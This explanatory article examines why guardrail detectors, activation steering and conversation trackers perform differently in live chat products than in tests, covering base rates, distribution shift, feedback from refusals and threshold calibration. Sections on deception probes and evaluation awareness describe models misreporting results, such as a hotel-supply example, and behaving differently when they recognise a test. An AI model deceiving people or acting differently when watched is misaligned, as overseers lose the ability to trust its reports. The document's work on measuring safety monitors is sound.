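# Why steering and guardrail layers behave differently in live use than in tests

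## What the layers do and what a test of one measures

Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually combine a language model with other components that run while people use the product. Some check the model's inputs and outputs, some push its behaviour in a direction the developer wants, and some follow a conversation and step in when it goes wrong. These components are runtime layers, which watch or change the behaviour of a model after its training is over. Developers test a layer before switching it on, usually on texts for which they already know the right answer.

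A good result in such a test does not always carry over to live use. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a filter for self-harm content that caught 96% of the self-harm posts in its test, and 98% of its alarms were correct. On 20,000 entries from internal logs of people's exchanges with language models, it caught 36% of the self-harm content, and only 30% of its alarms were correct.

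### Three kinds of layer

That filter is a detector, the kind of layer most people mean by "guardrail". A detector scores a text and triggers an action when the score is high. If someone asks Claude for working code to break into a computer, a detector may flag the request, and the app may then pass it to a less capable model.

Steering changes what the model does rather than judging a text. The developer can steer by adding instructions to the conversation or by altering the model's internal computation. For example, according to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company adds a reminder to the end of the user's message in long chats to help Claude keep to its instructions.

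A tracker keeps a running score across the turns of a conversation and acts on it. For example, a customer might send a support bot increasingly harsh insults. No single message is bad enough to act on, but the score climbs, and once it passes a limit the bot gets an instruction to answer the complaint and ignore the tone. Sharma (2026) built a controller of roughly this sort in *Gubernaut*, and *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) applies the idea to risk that accumulates over a conversation.

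Real products combine detectors, steering and trackers. For example, some of Anthropic's reminders are steering triggered by a detector, because they are sent when a classifier flags a message. The distinction is still useful to testers because each layer fails differently. A detector can misclassify a text, steering can be too strong or too weak, and a tracker can classify every message correctly but still intervene three turns late.

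### One turn from start to finish

The owner of a small web shop might paste a server log into a chat assistant and ask whether a stranger could get in through the login page. The question is honest, but an attacker would use similar words. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that harmful requests about hacking look very much like common and valuable defensive ones, so a detector has trouble avoiding false alarms without missing harmful requests.

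The first check can happen before the model writes anything. Software splits the text into tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes, and a detector (often a smaller language model) scores the whole text. If the score is above a set threshold, the detector acts. The check may cover far more than the user's question. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. A line in the shop owner's log could therefore trigger the detector even though she never typed it.

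If the developer steers by text, the extra instruction goes in at this point, and the model then processes it along with the question.

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A steering or guardrail layer can read or alter these activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them, trained on activations from examples that people have labelled. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights, averages the results over the whole text and compares the average with a threshold. Checking every exchange with a second language model of similar capability could double the cost of running the product, whereas a probe adds only a little arithmetic because the activations already exist. Google uses probes of this family in Gemini.

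Activation steering also happens here. In its simplest form, the developer finds a direction *v*, a list of numbers associated with, say, honest answers, and replaces the activations *h* with *h* + α*v*. The coefficient α sets the strength of the steering. Too small a value has little effect, and too large a value can damage the writing, which is one reason *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) counts how often a steered model repeats its own sentences.

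The model then produces the reply token by token, usually showing it on the shop owner's screen as it goes. A detector on the output therefore has to score unfinished text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic that first assesses the prompt alone, then checks the reply in batches of tokens, each time together with the preceding conversation. The system includes the conversation because a sentence that looks innocent alone can be the answer to a dangerous question.

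After a high score, the product may refuse before the reply starts, cut the reply off midway, rewrite it or hand the request to another model. In Zhang and Ren's system, detectors produce the scores, and a "policy manager" combines their results and picks the action. Anthropic says that when Claude's app switches to a weaker model, it stays on that model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. One borderline question from the shop owner can therefore affect which model answers her later questions. Anthropic also says that changing the model back may trigger the same safeguard again while the original request is still in the conversation.

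### What the numbers in a test mean

To test a detector, a developer runs it on texts already labeled harmful or harmless and counts the mistakes. Suppose a test uses 1,000 harmless texts and 100 harmful ones. If the detector flags 10 of the harmless texts, its false alarm rate is 1%. If it misses 8 of the harmful ones, its miss rate is 8% and its recall, the share it catches, is 92%. Raising the detector's threshold lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate.

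The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, depends on both error rates and on the base rate, which is how common harmful cases are in the traffic. If harmful cases become rarer, precision falls even when the error rates stay the same. In the test above, 92 of 102 alarms are correct, about 90%. If the same detector runs at the same error rates on 100,000 live messages, of which 100 are harmful, it catches 92 and raises 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in twelve is correct.

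Live traffic is unlabeled, so the developer can't measure these rates directly. The flag rate, the share of all traffic that the detector flags rightly or wrongly, is easy to measure, and developers often use it to set thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues tuned some of theirs to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. But a steady flag rate is little evidence of how many cases the detector misses, because missed cases aren't flagged.

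A developer may also choose to accept a high rate of false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, expecting many false alarms, because it judged that a miss could be catastrophic. It later retrained the detector on narrower rules, and in its own testing the number of biology requests that fell back to another model dropped by about 85%. The false alarms annoyed users in the meantime, but the layer was working as Anthropic intended. A tester is concerned with how far live results differ from those the test led the developer to expect.

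A test measures a layer's average performance. For a detector on inputs, the average is taken over the test's inputs. For a detector on replies, or for steering, it also depends on the replies that were included in the test or that the test's model wrote. A different set of inputs or replies can change the result, even if the layer handles each text exactly as before.

A detector's false alarm rate depends on the mix of harmless texts it receives. For example, a hypothetical detector flags 30% of harmless questions about computer security and 0.4% of all other harmless questions. Security questions make up 2% of the harmless test texts, so the overall false alarm rate is about 1%, which seems acceptable. The developer then sells the product to system administrators, half of whose harmless questions concern security, and the false alarm rate rises to about 15%.

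### When live text differs from test text

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a layer was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Subjects, languages, lengths and the share of harmful cases can all shift. The replies can shift too, because test sets often contain replies by people or by some other model, while the live layer handles on-policy output, meaning text that the deployed model produces under its real settings. The deployed model can also change. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, report a probe whose false alarm rate rose from 1% to 15% after an update to the model it was reading, while the threshold stayed the same.

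*Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough, with mathematical guarantees about how often those answers will be right. The guarantees apply only to the distribution on which the developer certified the system, and some shifts away from it are easier to repair than others. When the mix of cases changed but each kind of case stayed the same, reweighting the old data brought precision back from 0.753 to 0.935, although the system then answered fewer requests. When similar-looking inputs began to call for different answers, reweighting could not help and the developer needed fresh labels. Under a stronger shift of this sort, the recalibrated system stopped answering altogether.

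In a chat product, the second situation could arise if a phrase that used to be a joke became a common way of asking for drugs. The text would be the same as in the test, but the right decision about it would have changed.

### When the layer changes the conversation

The layer does not cause any of the differences between live and test text described so far. But when a layer acts, it also changes what comes next, which would make live text differ from test text even if the test set were a perfect sample of last month's traffic.

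In an open-loop test, the layer's actions do not change the inputs that follow. For example, a developer runs a new detector over a saved conversation from before there was any detector. In four messages, a man asks how to get mould off his bathroom tiles, then whether bleach and ammonia are safe together, then how long to air the room, and finally says thank you. The detector wrongly flags the second message and passes the other three. The third message is about airing the room whether or not the second is flagged, because the conversation has already been recorded.

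When the same man uses the live product, his second message gets a refusal. Without an answer, he has no reason to ask about airing the room. His third message instead says that he has already poured both into a bucket and his eyes are stinging, and asks what gas this is. A detector built to catch questions about toxic gases may well score this message higher than the one before, and the refused question is still part of the conversation. The detector flags the third message too, and the man either swears at the model or stops writing. The test file had one false alarm, but the live conversation has at least two, the second on a message that isn't in the test data. A closed-loop test, in which the model and the user respond to what the layer did, could have revealed this.

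The man is invented, but people do react to refusals in both of these ways. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes one student who took two turns to get a usable answer by rephrasing a question ChatGPT had refused, and another who replied with an insult and left. In these cases ChatGPT itself stated its limits, rather than a separate detector blocking the exchange, but that difference probably matters little to the person reading the refusal. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeated a refusal word for word, users escalated or stopped.

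The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" come from control engineering, and the difference matters in research on self-driving cars. An open-loop test scores the system on situations that an expert driver got into, while a closed-loop test scores it on situations that its own driving led to, including ones a good driver would never have been in. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the two tests can rank the same systems differently, and treats open-loop scores as proxy evidence.

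In machine learning, the same problem is called performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default and then acts on the prediction, which affects who defaults. In the data this can look like ordinary distribution shift, and the usual response is to retrain on recent data. But the recent data reflect the old predictor, and the new one will change them again, so the developer may soon have to retrain once more, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) observes. A developer who collects live chats to improve a detector is in the same position, because the chats reflect how people write when the current detector is running.

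Closing the loop in a test is difficult because someone has to play the user. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* uses a second, unsteered copy of the same model, which talks with the steered one for five or ten turns. This lets the steering affect the rest of the conversation, but a language model playing a distressed person may not write as distressed people do, so the simulated user can reintroduce distribution shift. Fixed scripts avoid this problem, but then the user doesn't react to the model. Sharma's scripted users, for example, became angry or apologised at set points, whatever reply they got.

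### The gap can run either way

Live results can also be better than test results, because many test sets are hard on purpose. OpenAI warned in its July 2026 safety report on the voice model GPT-Live that its tests concentrate on the areas where its existing models were least likely to respond well, so the figures don't show how the model performs across all live traffic. For GPT-5, OpenAI built a set of conversations that was meant to be harder than its standard set and expected lower scores on it. These figures measure how safely the models replied, but a detector will also look worse on a test full of borderline cases than it does in ordinary use.

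A layer can do worse on one measure and better on another outside its test. Zhang and Ren's self-harm filter missed far more on the chat logs than in its test, but its false alarm rate fell from 1.77% to 0.37%. Feedback can also help, because a user who rephrases after a mistaken block may get the answer on the second try. A test on single messages would still count that block as a failure.

So a developer can't forecast live performance by subtracting a fixed amount from a test score. The developer has to work through the possible causes of the difference, starting with the choice of test text, since every later number is an average over it. The next step is to set the threshold, which depends heavily on how rare real cases are. Both steps are easiest with short, complete texts, so long inputs and half-written replies need separate checks. Steering needs tests of whether the correction lasts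 and what else it alters. A tracker needs tests on whole conversations, preferably with someone who reacts to the replies. After that, the developer can introduce the layer to real traffic gradually and keep measuring as the traffic and the model change.

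## Choosing test text that resembles live text

Developers usually start testing a new layer with text that is easy to get, such as labelled public posts, messages written by a language model, or replies saved from an older system. Any of these can differ from live text in ways that change a detector's score. The self-harm filter's recall fell from 96% in its test to 36% on chat logs, and its developers went on to look for the cause.

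### Human posts and chat logs

Zhang and Ren built that filter from Reddit posts, using posts from a forum called SuicideWatch as examples of self-harm and posts from a forum for teenagers as harmless examples. They trained the filter on 80% of the 40,000 posts and tested it on 10%. The filter therefore learned to tell the two forums apart, and the test measured how well it did that.

The chat logs contain people's prompts and the model's replies, on any subject. Five people labelled each entry, and Zhang and Ren kept only the entries on which all five agreed. This probably made the logs easier to classify than real traffic, because it removed the ambiguous cases. The published percentages imply that 89 of the 20,000 entries involved self-harm. The filter caught 32 of them and raised 74 false alarms.

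Part of this bad result comes from the rarity of self-harm in the logs rather than the wording of the text. About half of the test posts came from SuicideWatch, whereas only 0.4% of the log entries involved self-harm. At the error rates from its test, the filter would have caught about 85 cases in the logs and raised about 350 false alarms, for a precision of about 20%. Its actual precision was 30%, so the rarity of self-harm is more than enough to explain the fall in precision. It can't explain the fall in recall, which depends only on the harmful cases. The 57 missed cases look like a bigger problem for this filter than the false refusals that lead Zhang and Ren to call such guardrails almost unusable.

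They had two hypotheses about the cause and ran five experiments. The first hypothesis was that machine text differs from human text even when the meaning is the same. To test it, they had a small language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts and ran the filter on the paraphrases. Recall fell from 96% to 70%, while the false alarm rate barely changed. More than 98% of the paraphrases scored above 0.8 against their original posts on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum.

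That similarity check can miss important changes in meaning. In one pair, which scored 0.91, the paraphrase kept three sentences of a long post and dropped the one in which the writer says they feel alone. The filter classed the post as self-harm and the paraphrase as harmless. So the fall to 70% probably reflects both machine wording and lost content. A paraphrased Reddit post also isn't much like a chatbot's reply.

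The other hypothesis was that people use language models for far more than the two forums cover. For example, a filter whose only harmless training examples are teenagers' posts has no examples of harmless questions about code. Zhang and Ren ran the filter on the logs, had people check its alarms, and used the false ones as new training examples. They retrained one filter with the teenagers' posts still included and the false alarms added as a third, "neutral" class. For another, they replaced the teenagers' posts with the false alarms as the only harmless text.

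| Harmless text used in training | Recall on the filter's own test set | Recall on chat logs | Precision on chat logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' posts | 96% | 36% | 30% |
| Teenagers' posts and false alarms from logs | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| False alarms from logs | 96% | 96% | 75% |

The three filters perform almost the same on their own test sets, so those results alone would not help a developer choose between them.

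The large improvement in recall is surprising, because the added log text was all harmless and gave the filter no new examples of self-harm. Zhang and Ren don't explain it. Perhaps the original filter relied on the style of SuicideWatch posts, and more varied harmless text made it rely on what people were saying. They also don't say whether they kept the log entries used for retraining out of the 20,000 used for testing. If some were in both, the new precision figures are too high, because the filter had already learned that those entries were harmless.

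Zhang and Ren's last experiment used two public test sets, ToxicChat and one from OpenAI. Accuracy was high because few of the texts concern self-harm, but precision and recall were low. They blame the low scores partly on the labels. ToxicChat, for example, has a self-harm label on a message from a man who wants to encourage his wife's wish to weigh more than 600 pounds. They call that an annotation error, but their own definition of self-harm includes eating disorders, so another reader could agree with the label. The labels in a public test set follow someone else's policy, so a developer should relabel the texts under the product's own rules before using them.

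Public test sets may also have leaked into a detector's training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that the accuracy of one detector, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 newly written ones. Leakage could explain the drop, but the new prompts were not live traffic and may have been harder.

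### Synthetic messages and real ones

Zhang and Ren could retrain on real logs, but many developers can't because the logs are private. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for this situation. Goodfire sells the kind of tool it was testing, so it had an interest in the result.

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents. To avoid training on customers' personal data, Goodfire trained the filter only on messages written by a language model. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message alongside the main model, and a probe on the small model's activations classifies each token as personal data or not.

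Goodfire compared two main kinds of probe, one that reads the raw activations and one that reads the output of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that turns each list of activations into a much longer list in which almost every number is zero. The few nonzero numbers tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Here the longer list had 32,768 entries, eight times as many as the original. Goodfire trained the autoencoder on ordinary English and Japanese web text, without labels, and left it unchanged while training the probe.

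The test had three parts, each with messages in English and Japanese:

- synthetic messages like those in the training data;
- a mixture of these and synthetic messages that imitated the formatting of production messages and their mix of personal-data types;
- real production messages, which were more varied in format and length.

The probes on autoencoder features lost much less recall than the probes on raw activations when moved from synthetic to real messages. Goodfire doesn't establish why. One plausible reason is that a probe on raw activations can use any pattern that separates the synthetic examples, including habits of the model that wrote them. The autoencoder had already learned its features from web text, so a probe on those features has to use distinctions that also exist outside the synthetic data, which would make the quirks of that data harder to learn.

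Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, on the same synthetic data. DeBERTa did as well as the autoencoder probes when a detection had to match the exact boundaries of, say, an address, and better when covering half of the address was enough. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice for some uses, but argues that a developer who already runs the small model that the probes read can add more probes with almost no extra compute. Rakuten deployed the autoencoder probes.

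The result surprised Goodfire, because most earlier studies had found that autoencoder features gave no advantage over raw activations, and that probes on them often coped worse with new kinds of data. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference:

- the change from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the changes in earlier studies;
- its autoencoder was smaller relative to the model, and larger ones may split a concept into many narrow features that generalise badly;
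- its probes judged single tokens, where earlier ones judged whole prompts;
- much of its data was Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

Some evidence supports the language explanation. On English text alone, the autoencoder probes did not beat the raw ones, which is what the earlier studies would predict. But Goodfire made that comparison on synthetic data and used different autoencoders for different languages, so the question is still open.

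Synthetic data can also fail by leaving out kinds of conversation that occur in live use. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Language models wrote the training conversations from a definition of the concept and an example, and sometimes also from a description of the kinds of conversation in the test. He scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

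With only the definition, the probes for instruction-following reached 0.71 after 590 examples. Probes trained on the same kinds of text as the test reached 0.98, so the activations contained the necessary information and the problem was the synthetic data. A probe for high-stakes situations needed much less variety in its training data. When Checkervarty trained each probe on one kind of conversation and tested it on the others, the high-stakes probe scored 0.98 on synthetic text and 0.87 on real text, while the instruction-following probe scored 0.80 and 0.59. The team that built the Gemini probes also found that probes need diverse training data to generalise.

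Checkervarty studied training data, but the result also matters for tests. If a concept detector generalizes poorly between kinds of conversation, a good score on one kind is weak evidence that it will work on another, so the test needs examples of every kind users will have. The lower scores on real text also suggest that testing only on synthetic text will make a detector look more general than it is.

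### Replies by the deployed model and by others

If a detector runs on replies, it also matters who wrote the test replies. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) measured how a probe's performance changes when it moves from other writers' replies to the model's own (on-policy) replies.

Researchers trained probes to detect deceptive replies, using a dataset that pairs each prompt with a truthful and a deceptive answer, written in advance by people or by other language models. In models above one billion parameters, a threshold that caught 90% of the deceptive replies in this dataset wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the truthful ones. The researchers then had the models write their own truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompts. When they applied the original probe to an 8-billion-parameter model's own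 answers, thresholds that caught nearly all the deceptive ones also flagged more than half of the truthful ones.

The prewritten answers were terse and the model's own were not, so the probe had probably learned a boundary that suited only the prewritten style. In a 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on the model's own answers raised few false alarms on such answers, up to a recall of about 90%, but did badly on the prewritten ones. Training on the model's own text therefore helps when the live text is also the model's own, as it is for a layer that checks replies, but it isn't better in general. Hollinsworth and colleagues used their detector to check data for further training rather than to screen live chats, so the false alarm rates don't come from a live product.

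Even replies from the right model can differ from live ones if the developer had to instruct the model to behave a certain way. Ordinary users can rarely get a model to lie by asking, so researchers instruct it to lie and collect the replies. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes detected instructed deception almost perfectly. But when the models deceived without instruction, the probes did little better than chance at telling the deceptive answer from the truthful one, although the sample was small.

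Some of that failure may come from the labels. In one example, an AI system manages a hotel chain's food deliveries to refugee shelters, and recent deliveries contained only 60% of the promised supplies. When the coordinator asks how the programme is going, the system claims, in the answer labelled deceptive, that it is meeting 82% of its commitments. The probe gave this answer a lower score than the truthful one. But the system also admits the 40% shortfall in the same answer, so a reader might call it muddled rather than dishonest.

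Instructed lies can be mislabelled. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that a prompt to play a role may lead a model to adopt the false belief, in which case the answer is false but isn't a lie. Someone has to check what the reply contains, because neither the instruction nor an automatic label is enough to establish whether it is a lie.

### When the model can tell that it is in a test

Test replies can differ from live ones even when the deployed model writes them under its real settings, because the prompts look like a test. A model's ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, a detector that checks its replies is tested on different text from the text it checks in live use.

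*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The real transcripts came from public sources, so the figures could differ on one company's traffic. The study doesn't show that models recognise tests without being asked, or that they act differently when they do.

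Models may recognize tests partly by their formatting. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested smaller, openly available models on prompts where a benchmark-like format no longer signaled a test. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, from 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, and some models that had done well on the ordinary transcripts dropped to chance. Testers can remove such cues, for example by rewriting multiple-choice questions as ordinary messages.

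Evidence on behaviour is more mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Perhaps any sentence that stresses the stakes makes these models more cautious, whether it mentions grading or real use. Most of the differences for individual models were not statistically significant, and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%.

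The averages that Nayan and colleagues report can be used to estimate roughly how such a change would affect a layer's score, though they didn't run a detector on the replies. A detector that reads only the user's message gets the same text either way, so its score doesn't change. For a detector on replies, suppose that 1,000 harmful requests lead to 180 harmful replies in live use and 132 in the test. If the detector catches 90% of them in both settings, it misses 18 in live use and 13 in the test. The tester measures recall correctly but underestimates by about a quarter how many harmful replies reach users.

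The detector misses even more if the extra 48 live replies are of a kind it handles badly. If it catches only half of them, its live recall is 79% instead of 90%. For steering meant to reduce harmful compliance, the test can instead understate the benefit, because the model complies less in the test even without steering, which leaves less for the steering to correct.

An easy check is to count how often the model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, compares how often this happens on safety tests and on deployment prompts, and finds similar levels except on the jailbreak tests. A low count is weak evidence, as the report notes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found no mention of being tested in more than 93.9% of samples from six models, although a simple probe on their activations could separate test prompts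 from real ones. That probe may have detected the format of the prompts rather than whether they were tests, a risk that *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) demonstrates for one model.

The same weakness can affect a guardrail probe. If a developer takes all harmful examples from a benchmark and all harmless ones from real chats, the probe can score highly by detecting which texts came from the benchmark.

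### Building a test set without real messages

Suppose a clinic wants a self-harm detector for its booking assistant, and privacy rules forbid the developer from reading patients' messages. The studies above suggest the following procedure, although nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Describe the traffic without reading it. The clinic may be able to supply counts of languages, message lengths, subjects and attachments. Goodfire's imitation of production formatting shows how a developer can use such a description. The clinic should merge very small groups, because a count of one can identify a patient.

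2. Write the labelling rules with the clinic's staff, and list the kinds of conversation the detector has to handle. The list should include harmless messages that look alarming, such as a patient booking a follow-up after an overdose or joking that the waiting list is killing them. For each kind, collect both harmful and harmless examples. Then train a small probe on one kind and test it on the others, as Checkervarty did, which requires no live data. If it does badly, the test set needs plenty of examples of every kind. If it does well, some caution is still in order, since his scores were lower on real text.

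3. Take user messages from several sources, such as different language models, volunteers who agree to have their messages used, and relabelled public chat logs. The organisation's own staff can help too. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute used its staff's own sessions with a coding assistant as examples of real use. Receptionists could book their own appointments through the clinic's assistant. Each source should supply both harmful and harmless messages where possible, so that the detector can't get a good score by recognising the source.

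4. Have the deployed model write the replies, with its real instructions, tools and steering switched on. If a language model wrote whole conversations, keep only the user's opening message and let the deployed model answer it. People should then label each reply by its content.

5. Check whether the conversations look staged. The developer can mix them with the staff's real ones and ask the deployed model which are tests. The replies in both groups should come from the same model, because Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Rewrite the conversations that stand out and run the detector on both versions. If its score changes much, the original score depended partly on the staging.

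6. Set aside some sources entirely, so that they play no part in training or in choosing the threshold, and report results for each source and kind of conversation separately. Small groups need care. A detector that catches all 50 harmful examples of one kind could still have a miss rate of about 6% on that kind, at the usual 95% confidence level.

7. Ask whether the rules forbid all use of real messages or only training on them. Goodfire trained without access to Rakuten's production messages, yet the evaluation included real ones. The clinic might likewise run the finished detector inside its own systems, have authorised staff check a sample of the decisions, and send the developer only the counts. If even that is impossible, the developer can compare scores on plain synthetic messages with scores on those that imitate the clinic's traffic. A large drop is a warning that the detector is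 sensitive to format, but a small one doesn't show that it will work on patients' real messages.

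## Setting the alarm threshold when real cases are rare

Developers usually set a detector's threshold by fixing a limit on false alarms and choosing the setting that catches the most harmful cases within it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this for an Anthropic system that screens for chemical-weapons content. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one with the highest recall on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. One condition was that the false-alarm rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations could rise by at most half a percentage point.

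Half a percentage point sounds strict. Whether it is strict enough depends on how rare harmful cases are in live traffic.

### What an alarm means when harm is rare

Suppose a chat product handles a million exchanges, each a user's message and the model's reply, and 100 of them are harmful. A detector with 90% recall catches 90 of the 100. If its false alarm rate is 0.05%, it also flags about 500 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. About 15% of the roughly 590 alarms are therefore correct. On a test set that is half harmful, over 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

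If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

When π is tiny, half the alarms are correct if *f* is about equal to π*r*. In the example, that requires a false alarm rate of about 0.009%, less than a fifth of the current rate.

| Share of exchanges that are harmful | Precision at a 0.05% false alarm rate | Precision at a 0.38% false alarm rate |
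|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 8% | 99.4% | 95.4% |
| 0.01% | 15% | 2.3% |

The two false alarm rates give nearly the same precision on the balanced test set, but in the million exchanges the higher rate produces 3,800 false alarms instead of 500.

The middle row uses the 8% rate of unethical cases at which *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict unethical behaviour by a model, reports precision. That is more realistic than half, but it is a rate of malicious user queries, the closest stand-in available, and harm is probably much rarer in many products. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) counts disallowed content in production in incidents per 100,000 assistant turns, and the rates vary from week to week. If the harmful exchanges in the example fell from 100 to 50 in a million, precision would fall from 15% to 8%.

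A developer can't easily measure the base rate either. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, people would have to label 10,000 random exchanges, on average, to find one. It is more practical to calculate the precision for several plausible base rates and check whether the lowest precision would be acceptable for the product.

The precision a product needs depends on what an alarm does. Precision of 15% may be fine if an alarm only sends the exchange for a second look, but it is terrible if an alarm closes the user's account. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream monitors for AI agents were on safe behaviour, and attributes this to permissive thresholds and broad criteria that also catch borderline cases. The share of wrong alarms would be higher in traffic with less unsafe behaviour than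 the test data.

### How false alarms add up over a session

A programmer who works with a coding assistant all afternoon might go through 200 exchanges, and the detector can raise a false alarm on any of them. If the errors are independent and the false alarm rate is 0.05% per exchange, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A single false alarm may spoil the session, for example if the app moves the rest of the conversation to a weaker model.

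The errors are rarely independent, though. The exchanges in a session share a user and a subject, and the detector reads the earlier messages along with each new one. A detector that wrongly flags one question about a server's login page is therefore more likely to flag the next. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that without independence the rate per exchange only gives limits on the rate per session. For a session of 200 exchanges at 0.05% each, the chance of a false alarm could be anywhere from 0.05%, if every exchange in an affected session is wrongly flagged, to 10%, if no session has more than one error.

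Suppose that 1% of sessions belong to security researchers, whose harmless exchanges trigger the detector 5% of the time, and that nobody else ever triggers it. The average false-alarm rate is still 0.05% per exchange, but now only about 1% of 200-exchange sessions have a false alarm. The researchers get about ten per session, which makes the product nearly unusable for them, and the average doesn't show this.

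Gao found a small example of this in a test of monitors for AI agents. One monitor raised two false alarms, a rate of 2.67% across all harmless cases. Both were in tasks that used the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14.29%. Two alarms are too few to estimate the Slack rate reliably, but they show why a developer should break the average down by type of user or task.

If the product's limit on false alarms applies to whole sessions, the developer should set the threshold on sessions too. The simplest way is to take a sample of harmless sessions, find the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that only the permitted share of those scores exceeds. This accounts for the dependence between errors without modelling it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to single replies. It treats a reply as flagged if any step crosses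 the threshold, and calibrates the threshold to limit false alarms over whole replies. In its experiment on solutions to mathematics problems, the false alarm rate stayed within the limit. A threshold calibrated this way has to be higher than one set on single steps or exchanges, so it also misses more real cases.

### From a public test set to production traffic

To set a threshold, the developer needs harmless text to count false alarms on. A public dataset is convenient, but the detector may flag a higher or lower share of it than of the product's own traffic.

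Cunningham and colleagues set two of Anthropic's systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In the first week after deployment, the older system, which has separate detectors for prompts and replies, refused 0.073% of production traffic. The second, which reads each reply together with its prompt, refused 0.038%. The WildChat rate was therefore 1.4 times the live rate for one system and 2.6 times for the other, so a developer can't correct for the difference with a fixed multiplier. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain why the ratios differ. In their tests the two systems guarded different Claude models, so the live traffic may have differed as well.

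Calibrating on other text can produce a much larger error in the opposite direction. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal computation, and a simpler one that looks for unusual text, on four small open models. It set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On real users' prompts from ToxicChat, one detector raised false alarms on 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. On WildChat prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target.

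Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that with a sample of only 200, chance alone could push the false-alarm rate to about 9%, but most of their results were higher. When they recalibrated the worst-affected detector on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold, which suggests that the kind of text mattered more than the amount. The Dolly prompts scored lower than real prompts, so the threshold was too low. Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat, which both contain real users' prompts.

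Recalibrating on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but on Llama 2 the same detector's average recall over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 97% to 57%. The 97% recall had depended on a threshold that flagged nearly a quarter of harmless ToxicChat prompts.

A threshold that produces no false alarms during calibration can still produce many when the tasks change. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents whose threshold produced no alerts on 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models. When the request templates and source formats changed, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. If the true false-alarm rate on the calibration tasks had been 8%, the chance of no alerts in 192 independent cases would have been less than one in a million, so most of the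 increase must come from the change in tasks. Raising the threshold to its calibrated level had also reduced the number of real cases the guardrail caught for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

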